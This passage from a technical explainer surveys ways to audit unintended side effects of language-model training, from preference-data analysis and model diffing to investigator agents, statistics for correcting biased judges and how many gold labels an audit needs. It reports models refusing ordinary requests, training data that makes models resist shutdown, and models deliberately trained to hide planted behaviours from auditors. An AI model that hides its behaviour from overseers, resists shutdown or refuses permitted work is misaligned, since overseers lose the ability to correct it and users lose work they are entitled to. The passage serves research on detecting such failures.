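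The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 40 = 0.00125, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. However, the auditor will miss more of the small but real changes. To miss fewer, the auditor can name a few main behaviours before training, such as compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones, and apply the strict threshold only to those. The auditor can treat surprises in the other tests as leads and check them again on new prompts.

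The follow-up test needs newly trained copies of both versions, not just new prompts. Testing the same two models on thousands of prompts can show that one complies more often than the other, but not whether the reward caused the difference. The OLMo experiments showed that two runs with the same reward can also produce very different results.

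## Searching for side effects nobody predicted

Controlled comparisons can show whether training changed a behaviour, but only if somebody thought to measure it. Some side effects have no obvious connection to the training data, so a developer who read the data would have little reason to suspect them. For example, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered after the model's release.

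Auditors can search more widely by reading the training signal before using it, comparing the model before and after training, or having another AI system question the finished model.

### Reading the preference data

A preference dataset shows which answers won but usually gives no reasons. One way to recover the reasons is to start with a list of possible ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied a reward model trained partly on 160,800 preference pairs that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 Turbo marked each dialogue for 19 features. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted to reward. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which a reward model might learn to favour by accident. The researchers then fitted an equation that splits each reward into parts:

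reward = baseline for the prompt + 2.09 if harmless + 0.81 if eloquent + …

Each number is a feature imprint, the amount a feature adds to the reward when all other features stay the same. Before training on this dataset, the reward model had imprints of −0.85 for harmlessness and 1.40 for eloquence. Training therefore moved the rewards towards the intended values, although the model still gave some reward for eloquence.

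In 26% of pairs, the trained reward model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. Some of these may be labelling errors. On pairs that the reward model ranked differently from people both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the people only 34% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model may make the same mistakes. The method's main limit is that somebody has to choose the features, so it can't find one that isn't on the list.

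*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does without a list:

1. A language model reads preference pairs and proposes principles that could explain them, such as "choose the shorter answer".
2. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group.
3. The method tests the remaining principles on the data and keeps those that perform well.

The result is a short constitution. Researchers check it by having a language model label the pairs using only these principles, then counting how often its labels match the originals. This check is weak for rare preferences, because a principle that affects only 2% of pairs can raise agreement by at most 2 percentage points, even if training on those pairs teaches a model something dangerous.

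In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) first look for differences between answers, then interpret them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a long list of numbers as a few active features from a fixed set.

1. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one answer's list from the other's.
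2. The sparse autoencoder describes each difference with about four of 32 features.
3. GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words. Another model checks the description against 300 other pairs.
4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, holding length constant.

They applied this to seven datasets, including one from LMArena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The strongest preference in the LMArena data was against refusals, which lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points. Where this feature was strong, one answer typically refused a toxic request correctly while the other often complied, and users overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

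A reward model trained on these labels scored 8.9% on the safety part of a benchmark where guessing would score 25%. When the researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed the feature most strongly, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark. This is good evidence that the method found a cause of the unsafe behaviour. Inverse constitutional AI missed this preference when Movva and colleagues ran it on the same data, though they were comparing it with their own method.

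A reward model may also generalise wrongly from a feature that predicts which answer wins. In another dataset, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a predicted win rate 34 points lower. The annotators were mostly centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggest they disliked these answers because sustainability was irrelevant to the question. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of sustainability, even in answers to questions about it.

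An auditor could run this procedure on a judge model's verdicts or the winners of a majority vote instead of human labels. The regression would show which features the signal rewards, but somebody would still have to decide which of those features are unwanted. This summary of the signal would also be incomplete, since these features captured only about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about human choices. Traits carried by unrelated data might not appear in it.

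Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a similar analysis to decide what a model should be allowed to learn. They looked for concepts that separate preferred from rejected answers in Dolci, a widely used open preference dataset. This led them to find that a model was less resistant to jailbreaks after preference training on Dolci. Developers can respond by removing the pairs responsible or by subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward.

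### Predicting effects from ordinary-looking data

Even a careful reader may not foresee what a model will learn from its training data. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for datasets with surprising effects. It generated datasets of about 150 questions and answers, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each, and favoured those that looked ordinary to AI judges but changed the model's behaviour in a way the judges did not predict. The search produced 6,575 datasets that each induced at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. In 72% of cases, the dataset also induced the behaviour in all five other models they tried.

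They asked machine learning researchers to read examples from 64 of these datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each would cause. The 21 who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

This comparison makes GPT-5.6 Sol look better than it was, because the model often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the human researchers. If only the behaviour that the search had aimed for counts as correct, the model still did clearly better than the researchers, scoring 57% to their 21%, while guessing would score 12.5%.

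The researchers searched for misleading data, so ordinary datasets may be easier to interpret. The model also learned by imitating examples rather than from preference pairs, and some effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the training. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to clear a model just because its training data look harmless.

### Comparing outputs before and after training

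Model diffing is a search for systematic differences between two models. The simplest kind needs only their answers. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used the following steps:

1. Both models answer the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations with chatbots.
2. For each prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two answers.
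3. Software groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model uses more tables".
4. A judge model tests each hypothesis on 500 new prompts.

The last step produces two measures. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the judge detects the difference. Accuracy is the share of those prompts on which the hypothesis gives the right model.

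Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found several changes that Google had not documented. The share of answers with tables, for example, had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. They also examined a Qwen model that other researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. The method found the harmful advice with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. It also found that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. A second version, which used a sparse autoencoder to find differences, missed the change in length.

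Both versions failed on a model trained to assume, without mentioning it, that the user is a woman. Few of the prompts could draw out this assumption, and the answers never stated it. The methods did detect that the answers had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the training.

Rare behaviours are hard to find this way. If training changes the answers to one prompt in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a single example would not form a group. Auditors can improve their chances by choosing prompts related to the behaviour they suspect, but this approach has some of the same limits as a test battery.

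### Comparing activations

A change that rarely appears in answers may still be visible in the activations. One approach calculates the average difference between the two models' activations on the same text, then adds a magnified version of that difference to the trained model's activations as it writes. If training made the model more likely to bring up submarines, for instance, the magnified difference may make it mention them when asked about something else.

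A crosscoder, a more detailed tool, is a sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models together, some shared and others found in only one. Researchers look at which texts activate the features found in only one model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the models. It found features relevant to the trained behaviour in all 10 of its test models, compared with six for an earlier crosscoder. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different internal structures. Without researchers specifying what to look for, it found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model.

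Persona vectors test for particular traits. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), software can extract one from nothing more than a written description of the trait. It contrasts the model's activations when it shows the trait with those when it does not, and the difference gives a direction, v. An auditor can then calculate

shift = v · (average activations after training − average activations before)

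The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose activations had only two numbers and the vector for flattery were (0.6, 0.8). A change of (0.6, 0.8) would give a shift of 1. A change of (0.8, −0.6) is equally large but would give a shift of 0, because it is at right angles to the flattery vector. The calculation takes so little compute that it can be repeated for hundreds of traits, but somebody has to name each one, so the method is closer to a large set of tests than to an open search.

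*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that tools for reading activations generally worked best when the auditor had an earlier model for comparison. Outsiders who audit a commercial model often lack one, but developers who audit their own label-free training run are unusually well placed to use these tools, because they have the starting model and perhaps also a control trained with gold or random rewards.

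### Letting an AI auditor ask the questions

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, automates probing a model through conversation. A person writes a short instruction describing a situation to explore. An auditor model turns it into a scenario and talks to the target model over several turns, and a judge model scores the transcript for worrying or strange behaviour. Bloom, released two months later, generates a set of tests for a behaviour the user names. Petri 2.0 followed in January 2026 with 70 new scenarios and changes that make it harder for the target to detect that it is being tested.

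An investigator agent has more freedom because it chooses its own questions, follows up on odd answers and reports suspected problems. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such agents succeed, using 56 target models built from Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

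The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and made 10 guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and batches of user messages written by the model | 53.2% |
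| Chat and batches of answers whose openings the tool supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools push the model out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned not to reveal its secret. They also use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the investigator had to write these prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The investigator never used text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it without the second model.

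Tools could also mislead the investigator. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which wasted the investigator's time. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own. They more often found models that defer to mistaken users (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat) but less often found models with strong views on animal welfare (37 compared with 60). Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, so its results depend on the choice of scenarios.

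Tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, but lowered it by almost 4 percentage points on models trained with the stronger method. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried persona vectors for characters such as a pirate and a cartoon villain, but left them out after these vectors did worse than others in early tests.

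The 58% figure partly reflects how the researchers built the models. Text continuation succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, perhaps because continuing a document resembles that training. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on models trained with example conversations and the stronger method for preventing confession. Those models may be more similar to models trained without labels, because label-free training produces no documents describing the side effect.

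Wrong guesses also don't lower the score. In a real audit, nobody would know which of the 10 guesses is right, or whether any is, so each would need a separate test.

### Whether planted behaviours are too easy to find

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's side effects, so researchers need planted behaviours to count how often a tool fails. The main objection to benchmarks like AuditBench is that training a model on one narrow behaviour may leave unusually clear traces, while a side effect of ordinary training might be more diffuse.

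Szablewski and colleagues tested this with models of about a billion parameters and three harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes. For each quirk, they trained several versions of a model in different ways and adjusted the training until every version showed the quirk about equally often. They then used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

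An investigator using the oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly on it. The rate fell to 16.3% in models that had learned the quirk from another model's answers, and to 10.8% when researchers had built it into a model's normal preference training, which is the method closest to how a real side effect would arise. Mixing in unrelated data alone did not reliably make a quirk harder to find. The models were small and the quirks trivial, but the results suggest that published success rates may greatly overstate how often investigators would find real side effects.

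In other ways, AuditBench may be too hard. Its models were trained to hide their behaviour, whereas a model that became more flattering through majority voting would not have been.

The best reply to the objection is that similar tools have found side effects that nobody planted. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, searched commercial models with a tool called SURF:

1. The user describes a type of failure, such as contradicting a user who is right.
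2. A model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features, such as "asks a yes-or-no question" or "concerns physics".
3. The target model answers, and a judge scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails.
4. The tool keeps the worst failures, makes their features more likely in the next round, and repeats the process.

When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request, apparently because it mentioned invoices and vouchers. In a search for unnecessary refusals, all 75 final results for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were real failures, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures come from a search for failures, so they don't show how often users would encounter one. However, most of the failures still occurred when the prompt was reworded.

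A companion tool, TURF, traces failures to the training data. Murray and colleagues used it on Tülu 3, a model whose developers published all their data, and found that many failures had simple causes. The cause was often an accidental correlation in the data, such as a style of question that nearly always came with one kind of answer.

AuditBench had an unplanned side effect. A language model checked 11,060 transcripts of the investigations for odd behaviour that the researchers had not planted. In about a fifth of them, the target model continued past the end of its answer and invented the user's next message. Nearly all of these models had received the stronger training against confession. Sheshadri and colleagues traced the fault to that training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained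 the worst-affected model, its rate on a targeted test fell from 66.3% to 0.6%. The checker also flagged other behaviours, but the researchers could not reproduce them in about 17,000 further samples.

These cases show that the tools can find real side effects, but not how many they miss. SURF also needs a description of the failure to search for, so it can find unexpected triggers for a known kind of failure but is less suited to finding a kind nobody has described.

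### Models trained on their own outputs

None of these studies reports using its tools on a model before and after the model was trained on its own votes, confidence or verdicts. The closest commercial examples are Claude models, since Anthropic uses its constitution to rank responses during training. But this ranking is only one part of their training, and Murray and colleagues did not try to separate its effects from those of the rest. It is therefore unknown whether the tools would find the side effects of a label-free method. A developer who had kept the starting model could test this fairly easily.

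The nearest experiment concerns AI systems that do alignment research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. Each method had about 30 minutes to train a small open model. The agents then saw its scores on three to five public safety benchmarks and tried to improve on them. The score for each benchmark was

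gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improved from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap. The agents aimed to raise the geometric mean across benchmarks, which is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve.

The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74% of their 1,601 methods drew on the target model's own outputs. Most of these methods are not strictly label-free, because the agents usually combined the outputs with labels from fixed rules and used benchmark scores to choose between methods. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, as well as nearly all the results from Petri.

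To guard against side effects, the researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. This check could miss a fairly large loss. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten selected models, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them, but all ten passed because each fall was small enough to be chance on its own. If rises and falls were equally likely, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 times. The true chance is higher because the runs shared test questions and some starting models, but the pattern still suggests a real loss that the check was too weak to detect.

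Chen and colleagues also note that reducing one problem can worsen another, citing earlier evidence that consistency training can reinforce misaligned tendencies a model already has. In a second experiment, they therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 try to reduce all ten problems at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet's best method closed 65% of the gap, while the version of Opus that Anthropic released closed 72%.

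In its summary of the work, Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are "only proxies for real-world misalignment". Some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark, it says, and the accepted methods may have harmed abilities nobody measured. The caution applies especially to the second experiment, where Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions to improve the Petri score. Petri therefore can't also serve as an independent audit of the result.

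## Checking a method with a small set of labels

A model judge can read 10,000 outputs cheaply, but its verdicts alone don't show how often it is wrong. If people also label a few hundred outputs, an auditor can measure the judge's errors and correct for them. The corrected estimate is defensible even when the judge is biased, provided that the labels were not used in training.

### Correcting a biased judge

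Suppose a judge flags 6% of 10,000 outputs as harmful. People then label another 400 outputs, drawn at random from the same source. The judge flags 24 of these, which is also 6%, but people find 36 harmful, or 9%. The judge has missed 16 harmful outputs (4%) and raised 4 false alarms (1%). If harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0, the prediction-powered estimate is

estimate = judge's average on the unlabelled outputs + average of (gold label − judge's verdict) on the labelled outputs

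Each miss contributes a gap of 1 and each false alarm a gap of −1, so the average gap is (16 − 4) ÷ 400 = 3%. The estimate is 6% + 3% = 9%.

The 400 labels would have given 9% on their own. What the judge adds is precision, as the standard errors show:

labels alone: √(0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 400) ≈ 1.4 percentage points

labels and judge: √(0.0491 ÷ 400 + 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 1.1 percentage points

The variance of the gap, 0.0491, is smaller than the variance of the labels, 0.0819, because the judge and the people agree on 95% of outputs, and the gap is 0 for those outputs. An auditor without the judge would need about 640 labels for the same precision.

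The judge also helps when the labelled sample is unrepresentative by chance. If people had found 11% of the sample harmful and the judge had flagged 8% of it, the labels alone would give an estimate of 11%. The corrected estimate would still be 9%, because it accounts for the judge having flagged a larger share of the sample than usual.

In *Prediction-powered inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) proved that confidence intervals built this way are valid whatever model supplies the predictions, though a bad model makes them wider. In a test on galaxy photographs, the method needed 189 labels to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, while standard statistical methods needed 449.

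The guarantee holds only if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the kind the judge scored, or the auditor reweights them to match. The labels must also stay out of every decision about training. Suppose a developer labels 400 outputs from each of 20 checkpoints that are all 9% harmful, then reports the checkpoint with the best result. Luck alone will make that checkpoint look about 2.7 percentage points safer than it is.

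The labels must come from the model under audit as well. It is tempting to measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them for other models, with the formula

true rate = (judge's rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, the judge catches 20 of 36 harmful outputs (55.6%) and wrongly flags 4 of 364 harmless ones (1.1%). It flags 6% of all outputs, so the formula gives (6% − 1.1%) ÷ (55.6% − 1.1%), or 9%. Using the same rates for another model may give a wrong estimate, because that model's harmful outputs may be easier or harder to catch. A small denominator makes this error larger.

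*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case in which correcting a judge's verdicts made a wrong comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did much better with Qwen's. Prediction-powered estimates that used labels from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times its actual lead. This is another reason to label outputs from both versions when comparing a model before and after training.

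### Why a judge saves at most half the labels

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on these savings. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, an unbiased correction can cut the number of gold labels needed by at most half, no matter how many unlabelled outputs the judge scores.

Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 outputs are harmful. The model is "right" 98% of the time, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least 20 mistakes. It must therefore wrongly flag at least as many harmless outputs as it catches harmful ones. The best such judge catches all 20 harmful outputs and wrongly flags 20 others. This narrows the search to 40 outputs, but each is as likely to be harmless as harmful, and only labels can show which are harmful.

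In numbers, the variance of the gold labels is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Once the auditor knows the judge's verdicts, 0.04 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.01 of it remains, which is just over half. In general, the judge can multiply the value of each label by at most

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and gold labels. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² cannot exceed ½ under their condition.

The limit matters most for the strongest models because their failures are rare. A judge that is right 95% of the time errs much less often than a model that fails on 20% of prompts, but more often than one that fails on 2%. The same problem arises with rare side effects in any model. In the comparison with human annotators described earlier, a judge agreed with people about safety 98.4% of the time, but if only 1% of outputs were harmful, its mistakes would outnumber the harmful outputs.

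A judge that makes fewer mistakes than the model can save more. If it makes half as many, the limit rises from two to four, though actual savings may be well below the limit. In the first example, the judge is wrong on 5% of outputs and the model fails on 9%, so the limit is 3.6, but the correlation between verdicts and labels allows a factor of only about 1.8.

In experiments by Dorner and colleagues on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts helped a little. The models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used. It assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. A judge could save more labels where judging is much easier, such as when it only has to recognise a refusal.

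The correction is necessary even when the judge is highly accurate. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Model A answers those 80 and 5 others correctly, and model B answers those 80 and 10 others correctly. The key marks each of these additional correct answers wrong, so A scores 95% and B scores 90%, even though B is more accurate. A model that graded itself this way would always score 100%, so its verdicts would not reduce the number of labels needed to measure its accuracy.

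### How many labels a rare side effect needs

Before collecting labels, an auditor can calculate how many a comparison requires. Suppose the harmful rate is p₁ before training and p₂ afterwards. The number of labelled outputs needed from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

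| Harmful rate before and after | Labelled outputs per version |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 |

The rate doubles in every row, but the auditor needs roughly ten times as many labels for each tenfold drop in frequency. A judge subject to the factor-of-two limit could at best halve the 2,300 labels to about 1,150. If the auditor tests 40 behaviours at the stricter threshold described earlier, the 2,300 rises to about 4,900.

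A small sample can still rule out common problems. If people find nothing harmful in 400 random outputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful outputs is below about 0.75%. That limit would be reassuring if the harm were rude replies, but perhaps not if it were instructions for making a weapon.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Random sampling uses most labels on outputs that are plainly fine. The auditor could instead label more of the suspicious outputs, but a plain average would then put the rate of bad outputs far too high, so each label needs a weight to correct for the uneven sampling.

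Suppose the auditor from the first example labels 200 outputs that the judge flagged and 200 that it passed. About 167 of the flagged outputs turn out to be harmful, and 8 or 9 of the others. That is 44% of everything labelled. Weighting each group by its share of all outputs gives

0.06 × 83.3% + 0.94 × 4.3% ≈ 9%

This is the right answer, but its standard error is about 1.35 points. If the auditor had labelled the two groups in their natural proportions, 24 flagged and 376 passed, the standard error would have been about 1.1. Most of the uncertainty is about how many harmful outputs the judge missed. Those are all among the passed outputs, and the auditor labelled fewer of these than natural proportions would have given.

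Targeting works better when harmful outputs are concentrated in a small group. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, and the judge's scores flag 500 outputs as suspicious, including 90 of the harmful ones. With 400 random labels, the standard error of the estimated harmful rate is 0.50 percentage points. With 154 labels on the suspicious outputs and 246 on the rest, it is 0.25 points. Random sampling would need four times as many labels to match that. The factor-of-two limit doesn't apply here because it assumes uniform random sampling.

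But only 10 of the other 9,500 outputs are harmful, so about three times in four, the 246 that people label will include none of them. The auditor would then see no misses and report an interval that is too narrow.

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, tested such designs on three sets of human preferences and on 19 question-answering systems. Their simplest design sorts outputs into ten groups by the judge's score and draws the outputs to label from each group in proportion to its size. Adding the best fixed correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0% to 5.3% in their main comparisons, because the grouping and the correction use much of the same information.

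Liu and colleagues also used a first round of labels to decide how to allocate the rest. Compared with allocating labels by the judge's scores alone, a cautious version of this reduced the error for 17 of the 19 systems, but it helped in only one of eight tests on preference data. The cautious version's 95% confidence intervals on the question-answering systems contained the true value 88% to 94% of the time. They recommend starting with the simple design, which seems right for an audit because a misleading interval does more harm than a slightly wide one.

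More elaborate methods choose outputs to label one at a time. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) estimate after each label which output would be most informative to label next. They give every output some chance of being selected, and give extra weight to selected outputs that had a low chance. Their method outperformed earlier ones on tabular data and images, but they did not test it on language models.

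*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses disagreement in meaning among a model's sampled answers to decide how to allocate labels. Majority-vote training could make this method less useful by removing the disagreement. The estimate would remain unbiased, but the method would save the auditor far fewer labels. Measuring disagreement in the model before that training might avoid the problem.

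### Spending scarce labels on training

Developers can also use a few gold labels to improve training, although an auditor can't reuse those labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with gold labels for 20% of them. Their method, CARE, uses small classifiers to predict whether each majority answer is right. It trains on the answers that the classifiers rate most likely to be right. Among the rest, it requests gold labels where a correction would change the training signal most, and drops the others. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

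| Labels used in training | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% gold, chosen at random, and votes for the rest | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% gold, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All gold | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Gold labels for randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, because wrong votes on the other problems still caused training to collapse. Much of CARE's advantage may come from dropping doubtful votes. Wang and colleagues also chose labels using the true size of each correction, which nobody would know in practice, but kept all the remaining votes. The 8-billion-parameter model then reached only 39.5%. Training only on the randomly chosen gold labels also worked better than adding votes for the other problems.

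ABC-Align, the method by Frankel and colleagues, keeps the pseudo-labels but corrects them. An unbiased correction has the same weakness in training as in an audit, because part of its noise depends on the number of gold labels and no quantity of pseudo-labels removes it. ABC-Align therefore accepts some bias in return for less noise. With abundant pseudo-labels, the best weight on the gold correction is

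a = B² ÷ (B² + V)

where B is the bias in the update from pseudo-labels and V is the variance that the best unbiased correction would leave. If B² and V are both 0.01, the weight is ½ and the expected squared error is 0.005, half of what either extreme would give.

Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model with gold labels for 1% of the pairs and pseudo-labels that were wrong 20% of the time. The model reached 77% accuracy on held-out pairs, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for the gold labels alone. In DPO training of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ABC-Align scored 72% with gold labels for 5% of the pairs, while gold labels alone scored 68% even when they covered 30% of the pairs.

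These experiments mostly created wrong pseudo-labels by flipping correct ones at random. This is the easy case because random errors largely cancel out. Frankel and colleagues also tried four real models as labellers. One was an untrained scorer that agreed with people 50% of the time, which is chance level. Its labels contain essentially no information about human preferences, yet ABC-Align still reached 71% with them, against 66% with gold labels alone. Some of the method's advantage must therefore come from something else, perhaps steadier updates.

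A cheaper option is to train a small model on the gold labels and have it label everything else. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) weighted each preference pair by the small model's confidence. With 20% of the human labels, their method outperformed standard DPO trained on all of them. However, they ran each experiment once and scored the results with a reward model, which may favor the same responses as the small model. Low weights on uncertain pairs could also hide a side effect that occurs mainly in ambiguous cases.

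The deliberate bias in ABC-Align would be a mistake in an audit, because the auditor's confidence interval would no longer contain the true value at its stated rate. A developer can accept a slightly wrong update if the model improves.

### When people cannot supply the labels

All these methods treat the gold labels as correct. If experts overlook a third of the harmful outputs, an estimate of 9% should be 13.5%, and the confidence interval will not account for the error. On tasks that people can't judge reliably, an auditor has to use a substitute for gold labels and rely on the assumption behind it.

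Labels are easiest to get from simpler tasks with known answers. The auditor measures the judge's error rate on problems that people can solve and assumes it is similar on harder ones. The stress tests described earlier give reason to doubt this assumption, because labels from an easy task did not reliably improve performance on harder ones. Judges probably also make more mistakes on harder tasks, so error rates measured on easy ones are likely to be too low.

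An auditor can label a model's answers without human judgement by waiting for outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a program runs for a year without failing. For most advice, though, a single outcome is weak evidence. If a model says that rice left out overnight is safe to reheat, and someone eats it and feels well the next day, the advice may still have been unsafe, since most such meals do no harm. The auditor would need many cases, and would need to know what happened to people who ignored the advice. By the time the results arrive, the developer may have replaced the model.

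An expert panel is quicker, and helps if the experts make different mistakes. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on executive decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers. Adding newer models also becomes harder as the original experts become unavailable. To compare a model before and after training, the same panel should therefore label outputs from both versions together, without knowing which is which.

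Some researchers use a few expert labels to calibrate a model that then labels the remaining items. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 test items and a calibrated model labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. That model may share the judge's mistakes.

An auditor can know the answers in advance by planting errors, such as false steps in sound proofs or hidden faults in working code, and then counting how many the judge catches. This assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as natural ones. Suppose the judge from the first example catches 80% of planted errors but still only 56% of natural ones. The formula for reusing error rates would then give (6% − 1.1%) ÷ (80% − 1.1%), or about 6.2%, when the true rate is 9%. The hidden quirks described earlier suggest that planted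 errors can be easier to find, because investigators found the quirks much less often when they arose through something closer to normal training. Planted errors are more useful for rejecting a judge than for approving one, since a judge that misses obvious faults is unlikely to catch subtle ones.
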